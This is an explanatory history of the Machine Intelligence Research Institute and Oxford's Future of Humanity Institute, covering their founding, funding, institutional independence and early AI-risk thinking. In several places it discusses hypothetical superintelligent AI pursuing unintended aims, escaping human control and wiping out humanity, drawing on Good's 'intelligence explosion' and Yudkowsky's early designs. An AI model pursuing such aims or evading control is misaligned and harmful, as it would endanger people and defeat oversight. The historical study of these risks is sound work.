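# Independent research institutes and the early study of AI risk: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and similar bodies

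## What were these institutes, and how far outside the university were they?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were the two best-known early centres of research into the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. MIRI is a charity in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. FHI was a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024. Both worked for years on a subject that no university department taught, and both were small. FHI started with three salaried researchers besides its director and had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

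Their shared concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. With AI, the fear is that a system far more capable than people (a "superintelligence") would pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

MIRI has published a short history of itself. For Oxford the main source is Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report of an institute where he was a senior researcher. Most of these dates come from the two of them:

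- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds the Singularity Institute in order to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner.
- 2003: By about this year Yudkowsky has decided that giving such an AI human values is a serious problem, and the institute has turned most of its research to it.
- 2005: The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford as a three-year project.
- 2011: FHI holds its first conference explicitly about AI and begins to hire technical AI safety researchers.
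- 2013: The Singularity Institute renames itself MIRI and concentrates on mathematical problems relevant to alignment.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on AI risk, and FHI's income rises substantially afterwards.
- 2018: Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became FHI's most important funder, grants the institute £13.3 million.
- 2020: Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising. In December Nate Soares of MIRI writes that the research push it began in 2017 has "largely failed".
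- 2024: MIRI announces that policy and communications now come before technical research. Oxford closes FHI on 16 April.
- 2026: MIRI campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

MIRI, the last entry, is now closer to a campaign than a research institute. MIRI (2025) listed two main teams, one for communications and one for governance, and only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Its governance researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), intended to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. MIRI's research scientists explain their reasoning in *The Problem* (2024), where they predict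 "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Soares, now MIRI's president, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* (October 2026). The same article gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as around 10%.

### A field without a paradigm

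Sandberg describes FHI's subjects as "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn (1962) first explains a paradigm as a concrete piece of successful science, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. People who share a paradigm seldom argue about fundamentals. They agree on which problems are worth working on, how to approach them, and what counts as a solution.

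Before a field has its first paradigm, none of this holds. Kuhn's best-known example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Another treated the two as equally fundamental. A third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, and had trouble explaining several of the attractions and repulsions that the others started from. These experimenters read each other's work and did real experiments, but each writer in such a field has to rebuild it from the ground up, and much of the effort goes into quarrels between schools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, this slows down even a school with a promising idea.

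Kuhn thought such periods could still produce discoveries. The school that saw electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and so arrived at the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. He doubted that anyone exploring nature at random would have found it. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then did more than anything else to get his theory widely accepted. So a partisan group with a hunch can discover things that a neutral collector of facts would miss, and the institutes' defenders make roughly this case for them.

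AI risk research in 2005 fits Kuhn's description fairly well, because its few researchers did not agree on what the problem was. Yudkowsky's institute saw it as a technical problem about one technology, which was how to build a machine that is smarter than people and has values that match theirs. Only a few years earlier, the institute had wanted to speed up the arrival of such machines. It had no settled name for the problem, and the term "alignment" came more than a decade after it changed its mind. FHI had a far broader ambition, announced on its first website in October 2005, to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It treated AI as one hazard among several and did not yet include it in its core research. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement.

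The institutes had no common method either. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Bostrom, at Oxford, and the physicist Max Tegmark had just published a statistical argument in *Nature* that put a bound on how likely whole classes of unknown catastrophe could be. FHI also made method one of its three main interests, studying how to think well about matters this uncertain. Researchers in a settled science rarely need to do that, since they learn their methods as students.

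The clearest evidence of what would count as progress comes from the 2010s, when, Sandberg recalls, AI practitioners were sceptical that there was "any real science" to AI safety. FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences partly in response. In 2005 most AI scientists ignored the subject, so there was hardly even a dispute about standards. Inside Oxford, however, standards were already diverging. FHI's members wanted insights that would help humanity steer its future, while the academics around them wanted papers they could recognise as scholarship. A paper could easily satisfy those academics without providing the insights FHI wanted.

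The label "pre-paradigmatic" is slightly flattering, because the prefix suggests that a paradigm is coming. Kuhn did not promise one. He called the road to a research consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and left open whether parts of social science had yet reached one. The comparison with electricity also fails in an important way. Franklin's contemporaries could all handle the glass rods and bits of chaff they disagreed about, but the researchers of 2005 disagreed about machines that did not exist, so no experiment on such a machine could bring the schools together.

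Kuhn observed that in the sciences, specialist journals, learned societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum have usually arrived with a group's first paradigm. A subject without a paradigm therefore lacks most of what universities look for when they recognise a subject.

### Four kinds of independence

MIRI worked outside the universities, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford, although people often describe both as outside. On FHI's memorial website, its former members call Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy its "organizational home", and for years FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford body. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Sandberg calls a sibling institute, also started inside a university, at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's former administrator as its founding executive director.

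"Independent" can mean several things here, and a body can have one kind of independence without the others.

The plainest kind of independence is legal. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), the American tax status for charities, so it can employ people, hold money and sign contracts in its own name. FHI was part of the university and had no separate legal identity, and its grants went into an account within the Faculty.

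MIRI chooses its own staff. Late in 2025 it was unsure whether to hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, partly because of its budget. At Oxford, members of the wider faculty sat on FHI's appointment panels. Sandberg called senior hires from disciplines other than philosophy "nearly impossible to arrange", which was a severe handicap for an institute that meant to combine philosophy with computer science, mathematics and economics. After 2020 the Faculty's freeze stopped new hiring altogether.

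FHI raised its own money but found it harder to spend. By Sandberg's figures, 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School (an interdisciplinary body within the university, endowed by the author James Martin), 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a single small grant released within the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Much of the £13.3 million from 2018 stayed unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

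MIRI has no such layer between itself and its money. It sets its own budget, and spent about $7.1 million in 2025, but its funding is insecure. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that about 350 donors and a matching grant brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI then received two further gifts, $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together were nearly four times the fundraiser's total. It depends so heavily on a few donors that it controls its money only as long as they approve of its work.

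The remaining kind is freedom from having to write what the journals of an established discipline will accept. MIRI had this freedom from the start, and some of its most influential early writing appeared on blogs. FHI had less of it than its reputation suggests. In the early years its members "felt strongly constrained" to produce work that other academics would find legible. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. Some of this research was on less relevant topics and was done to bring in money. The pressure eased once Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grants arrived in 2017 and 2018.

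The scores below are rough. The last column describes a typical department, and practice varies a good deal between universities.

| | MIRI | FHI | Ordinary philosophy or computer science department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Full | None | None |
| Control of hiring | Full | Weak, and none after 2020 | Moderate: it selects its own colleagues, within its discipline |
| Control of money | High, but dependent on a few donors | Moderate in raising it, weak in spending it | Weak to moderate: budgets follow teaching and topic-bound grants |
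| Freedom from disciplinary publication | Full | Partial at first, high from about 2017 | Low: careers rest mainly on peer-reviewed papers |

FHI probably had less independence in hiring than an ordinary department. A philosophy department can at least choose its own philosophers, whereas FHI needed the agreement of a department whose discipline many of its candidates did not share. FHI differed from its neighbours mainly in the questions it chose to study.

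The practical difference between the two institutes showed in 2020, a bad year for both. MIRI's leaders lost faith in their research programme and, over the next few years, changed the institute's purpose without asking any university's permission. FHI could not hire, although it had plenty of money and its members still believed in their research programme.

### Who tells the story

Nearly everything known about how these institutes worked internally comes from people with a stake in them. Sandberg warns that his report "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and calls it an epitaph and a kind of oral history, written from his own perspective with help from former colleagues. He admits failures, including FHI's neglect of university politics, but he describes the closing years from inside FHI. The memorial website also gives FHI's side, with the blame placed on "administrative headwinds".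 Neither source gives the Faculty's own account of its reasons. The funding figures also need care, because the shares above add up to 100% without including the European Union money that funded FHI's first major project.

MIRI describes itself differently to different audiences. On its history page, it says its original goal was to speed up AI. In its 2025 appeal to donors, it says it worked from 2000 to about 2022 on how to build AI without catastrophe, which leaves out the early years when it pursued that first goal. Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a statement he wrote as MIRI's chief executive, told senators that MIRI studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. By MIRI's own later account, it moved much of its effort to public communication that same year. These differences don't amount to deception, but a claim about what MIRI was doing in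 a given year is best checked against a document from that year.

Funders have published their reasons for many grants. These are valuable because they date from the time of the decision, but they were written by people defending a choice they had just made. Declared critics have the opposite incentive, and those who never worked at the institutes know them mostly through their publications and public quarrels. Journalists are more independent, though often less so than they seem. Tom Ough has covered FHI's history in an article and a book chapter, both of which the institute's former members recommend on the memorial site. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), a *Fortune* article, takes Soares's better-than-even odds of catastrophe from the same interview that Mint used, so the two reports count as one source.

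The most reliable evidence about the institutes comes from archived web pages, progress reports, grant records and dated papers. These records can establish what the institutes announced, published and spent. They are much less useful for judging whether the research was good, because that takes someone who understands the work and has no stake in the answer, and there were very few such people for most of this period.

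## Why did work on AI risk not begin in ordinary departments?

Private donors paid for both institutes at the start, but the two foundings otherwise had little in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence and needed money for programmers. Nick Bostrom was already working at Oxford when he sought funding for himself and some colleagues to spend a few years thinking full-time about humanity's future.

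### The Singularity Institute, 2000

Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute. He had left high school to teach himself, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), and he never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. But he had readers on the internet. The online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" from November 1996, when he was 17, and a first design for a superhuman AI from 1998. On 1 January 2000 he posted a "Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists. The Singularity here means the point at which minds smarter than ours take control of events. He founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. It began accepting donations in April 2001, once it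 had tax-exempt status.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that until 2000 he had aimed to get any superintelligence at all as fast as possible. He would have liked to simultaneously try every approach that might work, in a sort of open-source Manhattan Project.

This view rested on Yudkowsky's argument that a mind far smarter than ours would understand better than we do what is right, and would therefore do it. If life had no meaning and nothing was right, it wouldn't matter what the machine did, so a planner could ignore that case. Either way, he saw no reason to slow down. He later traced the mistake to the word "right", which he had implicitly equated with whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to accept.

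### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls noticing a problem in 2000 with a case he had thought he could ignore. Even if life were meaningless, people might prefer that an AI not kill them. On his premises this preference had no moral weight, but it gave anyone who held it a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that respected it. His argument was supposed to show that nobody had such a reason. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the work and would presumably rather not die whether or not life had meaning. So he set out to make what he thought was a small repair, a fallback morality that programmers could put into the AI in case it failed to discover one for itself.

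It led to the institute's first long technical document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001), in which Yudkowsky asked whether a transhuman mind would be benevolent or hostile and described the design features that he thought would make it benevolent. He still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money, and in July 2001 the institute began to develop its own programming language, Flare, to help create a superhuman AI.

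*My Naturalistic Awakening* traces the larger change in Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking to a science fiction story. During 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection. For the story, he then invented a physical effect that had no mind and did not evolve, but forced a particular outcome to happen, along with whatever earlier events would lead to it. He looked for what the three had in common and arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, which narrows the future to a small region of what is possible.

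That definition does not specify which region of possible futures an AI will steer towards. An AI of this kind needs a model that links its possible actions to outcomes, and a function that scores those outcomes. With a different function, it would steer just as powerfully towards a different future. Intelligence therefore does not guarantee good aims. Yudkowsky later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into generic tools such as computers with no programs to run.

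In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates this moment to late 2002 and says it forced him to admit he was not ready to write code. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. That April he told SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and existential risk, that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people.

Accounts disagree about when this happened. MIRI gives 2000–2003, and *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the last step in 2003. Some popular histories place the institute's turn to risk in 2005, the year it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky admits he is unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and says people who were there have already corrected him once, so the dated documents are more helpful than his memory. *Creating Friendly AI* rules out 2005 as the beginning of his concern. On its tax returns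 for 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

The reversal seems to have happened in two steps. Yudkowsky added safety to the plan within a year of the institute's founding, and about eighteen months later he gave up on building an AI soon. MIRI says it began in order to speed up AI, which is accurate about the motive. But the institute was thinking about safety before 2003, and for some years after that it still hoped to build the AI itself.

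### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005

Bostrom had far more formal education than Yudkowsky. His first degree, from Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and he then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. By 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He was also a transhumanist, part of a loose movement that hopes to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans, and he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence.

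James Martin had made a fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books, many of them about the future. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to institute legend, Oxford seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner, and Bostrom won him over. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he could no longer remember the order of the dinners.

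In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI's first three years. Bostrom got the money through a donor and a fundraising office, neither of which had to decide whether the long-term future of humanity was a branch of philosophy.

Martin gave money, and Sandberg remembers him also speaking up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and taking a special interest in its research. The Oxford Martin School gave FHI the job of looking for long-term issues, while its other institutes took narrower topics. It also expected every institute to be able to answer the question "so what?", which suited Bostrom's group better than a demand for another paper on an established problem would have.

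Sandberg, one of the first hires, had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had just finished work on an exhibition about the brain. In July 2005 he appeared before members of the philosophy faculty, explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design websites. He started in January 2006.

### How a department keeps a new subject out

To Sandberg, the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started. He writes that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI had none of these at the beginning. Grant panels want them for understandable reasons. Their members spend public money and must compare proposals that not all of them can follow in detail, and a good record in a known field is the easiest thing to defend if the project fails.

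FHI could win academic funding for a neighbouring subject, such as its European grant for enhancement ethics, because medical ethics was already a recognised field. Its researchers tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. Sandberg quotes an online comment from inside the institute warning that the less relevant work might also put off private donors.

Departments appoint people mainly to teach, so money is only part of the explanation. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom gave Ough a caricature of how his philosophy colleagues thought about hiring: when someone who teaches ancient philosophy retires after 40 years, the faculty hires another person to teach it. He was speaking after a long quarrel with that faculty, so it would be unwise to take this as a fair description. Still, the logic holds for most departments. No one taught a degree course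 on the dangers of superintelligence in 2000, so no retirement could create a vacancy in the subject.

Donor-funded research posts did not depend on courses, but candidates still had to satisfy the faculty members on FHI's appointment panels. Such a panel could be flexible, as when a group of philosophers appointed Sandberg, a neuroscientist, to a new institute with no established method. It probably helped that Martin's gift was paying for the post.

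Journals were another obstacle, because editors usually send a paper to a few specialists, and AI risk had hardly any. A philosopher could check the reasoning but had no special knowledge of the machines, while a computer scientist would look for a theorem or an experiment and find neither. This barrier is easier to infer than to document, and it was not absolute. In 2003, *Philosophical Quarterly* published Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, an idea at least as strange as dangerous AI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, published a piece on super-intelligent machines in 2001 in the newsletter of a professional society for computer graphics.

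Yudkowsky's academic publications came mostly by invitation. The editors of a volume on general intelligence asked him for a chapter, which he had drafted by 2002 and they published in 2007. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press, appeared in 2008 with material Yudkowsky had written about three years earlier. An author with no university post could publish academically, but he needed an editor who already wanted his work, and he had to wait years for it to appear.

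That leaves junior researchers to take the career risk. Someone on a short contract has two or three years to publish enough to get the next job, and the people hiring will compare their record with those of rivals in an established subject. A young computer scientist who spent those years on a danger that might be decades off would have been taking a serious risk. This argument is based on incentives and has little direct testimony to support it, but it fits the people who did go first. Yudkowsky had no academic career to lose. Bostrom had a doctorate on a respectable problem in probability, and he kept producing work on enhancement ethics alongside the stranger subjects.

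Putting safety first also lowered a person's standing outside universities. Yudkowsky recalls that enthusiasts trying to build human-level AI gave credit to people who had code, or who at least claimed to be ready to write some. Someone who said he first had to work out how to make the AI safe lost status at once, because there was no recognised way to work on that question. Yudkowsky thinks this partly explains why he took so long to stop trying to build human-level AI himself.

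These obstacles reinforce each other. Panels want publications, publications need referees, most referees hold academic posts, and posts are organised by discipline, so a subject can be excluded without anyone being hostile to it. This explanation fits FHI fairly well. Oxford readily housed the institute once someone else was paying, but it is hard to imagine the philosophy faculty setting it up with its own budget. The explanation fits the Singularity Institute poorly, because Yudkowsky's plan in 2000 was to hire programmers, and he describes no attempt to find a place at a university in his account of those years.

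### Credentials and preference

Yudkowsky had no degree, so he could not realistically have applied for a lectureship or led a research council grant. He could have enrolled somewhere, but a doctorate would have taken most of a decade, and he believed that every delay to the Singularity was a loss. Even after he began to worry about safety, he thought time was short.

Yudkowsky seems to have genuinely preferred to work outside universities, although this is hard to establish, since a person who cannot enter an institution has reason to say he would rather stay outside. His institute began in 2000 as an engineering project intended to build a world-changing product. A university department would have been an odd place for it, because universities expect research staff to publish and to have other duties, and Yudkowsky wanted a team to write software. He kept the same attitude after the software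 project ended. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI by itself, and so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

His lack of credentials mattered more after 2002. Until then he needed programmers and money. Once he had decided that he did not know how to build a safe AI, he needed to do research, recruit researchers and persuade other people that the research was sound, and a doctorate and a university affiliation help with all three.

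None of this applies to Bostrom. He had the degrees, and his place in the philosophy faculty put him in a position to get Martin's money. He did want to protect his researchers from the ordinary demands of academic life, but inside Oxford.

### The mailing lists

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians list, an online transhumanist community. Bostrom joined in the 1990s and often corresponded with Yudkowsky. Sandberg was also a member, as was Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who later worked at FHI. So much of the early staff of MIRI and FHI had met online before either institute existed.

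Like a department, these lists gave Yudkowsky readers who might tell him he was wrong. When he put a draft on the structure of intelligence online in 2002, a reader called Emil Gilliam suggested that his idea of an AI stuck too closely to the human mind. Yudkowsky dismissed this at the time but now thinks Gilliam had a point.

The lists were worse at catching the most important error. By his own count, Yudkowsky took about six years to see what his first AI design would do. The design relied on the assumption that knowing what is right is enough to make a mind do it, which philosophers have debated since Socrates. An ethics tutor would probably have raised the problem quickly.

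The idea of an uncontrollable superintelligence, however, did not come from the transhumanists. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, an academic series. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

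Good put the entire problem of AI alignment into that condition and said little more about it. Much like Yudkowsky in 2000, he wanted the machine soon, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early.

AI departments could have taken up Good's argument at any time in the next 35 years. It came from a reputable scientist, and for most of that period there were no transhumanist mailing lists to make it look disreputable. On the whole they left it alone. The Extropians therefore explain who founded the institutes, why both appeared within five years of each other, and why the founders were so willing to talk about the far future. They can't explain why the computer scientists had left the subject free. (The later effect of these connections on the institutes' reputations is a separate question.)

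### What AI scientists said when they looked

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI asked the study to consider the prospect that machines would reach or surpass human-level abilities, and to judge the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. None of them came from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

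Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the AAAI presidential panel worked in three groups, covering near-term issues, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. The organisers modelled the meeting on one held in 1975, at which biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA.

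Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested explaining to people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

Selman was franker about the mood in his slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, a later talk on how opinion had changed. The general feeling, he wrote, was that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel thought them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, which Selman attributed mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work.

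The panel's verdict is the best evidence that academics considered the claims and found them unconvincing, but it came too late to have caused the founding of either institute. The panel met more than eight years after Yudkowsky founded his institute and about three years after FHI opened. The verdict shows what senior AI scientists thought when asked, and it seems reasonable to suppose that they had thought much the same in 2000, when AI could do less. Fear for their careers cannot explain their verdict, because they were established scientists whose own society had invited them to speculate.

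Selman's explanation for the later change suggests that the panel had judged concern about the danger premature more than it had refuted the argument for it. Better machine vision made the machines in Good's 1965 argument seem closer, but it did not make the argument stronger or weaker. In 2009 each side could think the other was missing something obvious, because AI scientists judged urgency by the systems that already existed, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom judged it by the size of the possible loss and the possibility that a solution might take longer to find than the machine would take to build.

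There was also a more technical case for waiting. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (apparently the AI researcher Shane Legg, judging by a reply) objected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He added that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so cautious developers would not be first. His first point supports the academics, but if the solution would take that long, that is, if anything, a reason to start early.

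Another commenter there was blunter, and told Yudkowsky that AI researchers ignored him because his method was "vague to the point of uselessness", and that it was nonsense to blame academia's dislike of radical ideas. An anonymous blog comment is weak evidence about a profession, but it raises the possibility that people were rejecting this particular institute rather than the subject. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) took roughly that position in a blog post. The post said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion, but it did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for a donor.

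### Which explanation fits which institute

Yudkowsky would probably have founded the institute even if he had held a doctorate in computer science in 2000, because he would still have wanted a team of programmers to build a superintelligence quickly. That preference explains why MIRI worked outside universities for most of its early years. His lack of credentials became a real constraint only when he turned from building to research.

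Without Martin's gift, Bostrom would very likely have stayed at Oxford or another university as a philosopher who wrote about existential risk among other things, as he had since 2001. He would not have had an institute. FHI is the case that the barriers in funding and hiring explain, because Bostrom lacked money that was not tied to a discipline.

Computer science departments had professors with secure jobs and grants of their own, and could have put a few doctoral students on Good's problem without asking a philanthropist for money. They did not, because AI scientists doubted that it was a problem yet.

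## What did researchers do with the freedom they had?

Bostrom wanted FHI's researchers to spend nearly all their time thinking about humanity's future. Most of FHI's working rules were meant to make this possible within a university that had other work for its staff.

### How FHI worked

Nobody at FHI had to teach. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his staff as jewels and wanted to give them a setting with as few distractions as possible. This saved time, but the greater benefit may have been that, without a syllabus, the group could drop a topic when it stopped looking useful. Around 2010, FHI dropped human enhancement, which had been its main topic. Sandberg explains that the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and that AI and other catastrophic risks had come to look more important.

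FHI also held very few planning meetings. Its members mostly met to discuss ideas or present research, often informally, in a room surrounded by whiteboards. They regularly argued about how to choose topics. In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called the agenda "opportunistic", meaning that FHI would work on questions it could analyse and where an insight would help humanity most. He also kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard, and would not tell Ough how he calculated it. This loose structure suited a group of four better than a group of 40. Sandberg admits that having so little structure sometimes backfired, and that FHI handled its growth badly.

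Bostrom hired across disciplines because many of his questions spanned several. One example was whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software that would then think as the brain did. Judging whether this could work requires some knowledge of neuroscience, computing and microscopy, and the idea also raises the question of whether the copy would have rights. FHI held a workshop on emulation in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical "roadmap" the next year. Few people could do this sort of work. FHI's vacancies attracted plenty of applicants, but the institute often found them too narrow, and in 2018 it started a two-year Research Scholars Programme to train its own researchers.

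According to Sandberg, it is basically impossible to fire anyone at Oxford, so FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and could then let them go. This allowed it to take a chance on unusual candidates. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to "maybe about 30%" of them. He thinks the system favoured people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. It may also have favoured people who could afford to be out of a job when their contracts ended.

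A department protects unpopular research by giving someone a permanent post and leaving them alone. FHI's researchers could worry less about publishing in journals while they were there, at least in the later years. But if Sandberg's estimate is right, about seven in ten had to find other work after their first contract, quite possibly with an employer who judged them by how many papers they had published.

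### What the money allowed

Even on a small budget, Bostrom could excuse people from teaching, but choosing the topic was harder. For years, FHI needed money from people who wanted particular research done. For ENHANCE, its European project on enhancement from 2006 to 2008, FHI owed its funders a set of "deliverables".

FHI's first 40 journal papers date from this period, and it had another 32 in preparation. Bostrom and his three researchers would have had to write ten each in under two years to produce all 40 themselves, so the total probably includes work by associates or papers that people had begun before joining.

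Some of the enhancement research was good philosophy. Bostrom and Toby Ord published the "reversal test" in *Ethics* in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, the test is to ask whether it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to give a reason to believe the present level is the best one. Without such a reason, they may simply be attached to the way things are. One possible reason is that people have adapted their lives to the present level, so moving in either direction could be harmful.

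Sandberg gives these figures for FHI's main sources of income:

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Gifts from a small number of individuals |
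| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | Unrestricted |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Unrestricted |

The first four rows add up to about £4.2 million and are the basis of Sandberg's 60/20/20 split between the Martin School, Amlin and private donors. They leave out the money for ENHANCE, €2 million from the European Research Council for work on precaution under uncertainty, and $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. Open Philanthropy's second grant was more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the previous eleven years.

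Amlin's restricted grant meant that some of FHI's staff were working on reinsurance in 2014, the year the institute became famous for its work on superintelligence. Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers, and much of the industry relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes. Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error in those models could cause many companies to fail together. FHI's researchers studied biases in modelling and produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg found the work interesting and thinks it was useful, but concedes that it was "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford group.

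After 2017 FHI could largely decide for itself what to do. Its members set up groups with wide autonomy to study subjects such as biological risks and population ethics. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start an AI governance programme, which grew into FHI's largest team. FHI also funded doctoral students in subjects including law, engineering and zoology. By the end of the decade it had reached its peak of about 40 staff.

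Several of FHI's best-known ideas came before its large grants, on much less money. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg published in 2016. Suppose five laboratories have each found the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab means well but has a 10% chance of misjudging the matter and publishing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 laboratories it is about 88%. A group can therefore behave recklessly even if every member is careful, when any one of them can act for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give some weight to what the others have decided.

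Later work has had less time to become known, so the comparison is a bit unfair to the well-funded years. But Sandberg draws a similar lesson, that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. For most of FHI's history, the Martin School's grants were the closest it had to such funding.

### From a chapter to *Superintelligence*

In 2009, Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk, with one chapter planned on AI. He soon found that the risks from self-improving systems were a much deeper subject than he had expected, and the chapter grew until it replaced the rest of the book.

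An FHI study group on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can do) discussed his drafts and turned parts of the argument into separate papers. Its members wrote more formal versions of two claims that people worried about AI had been discussing for years.

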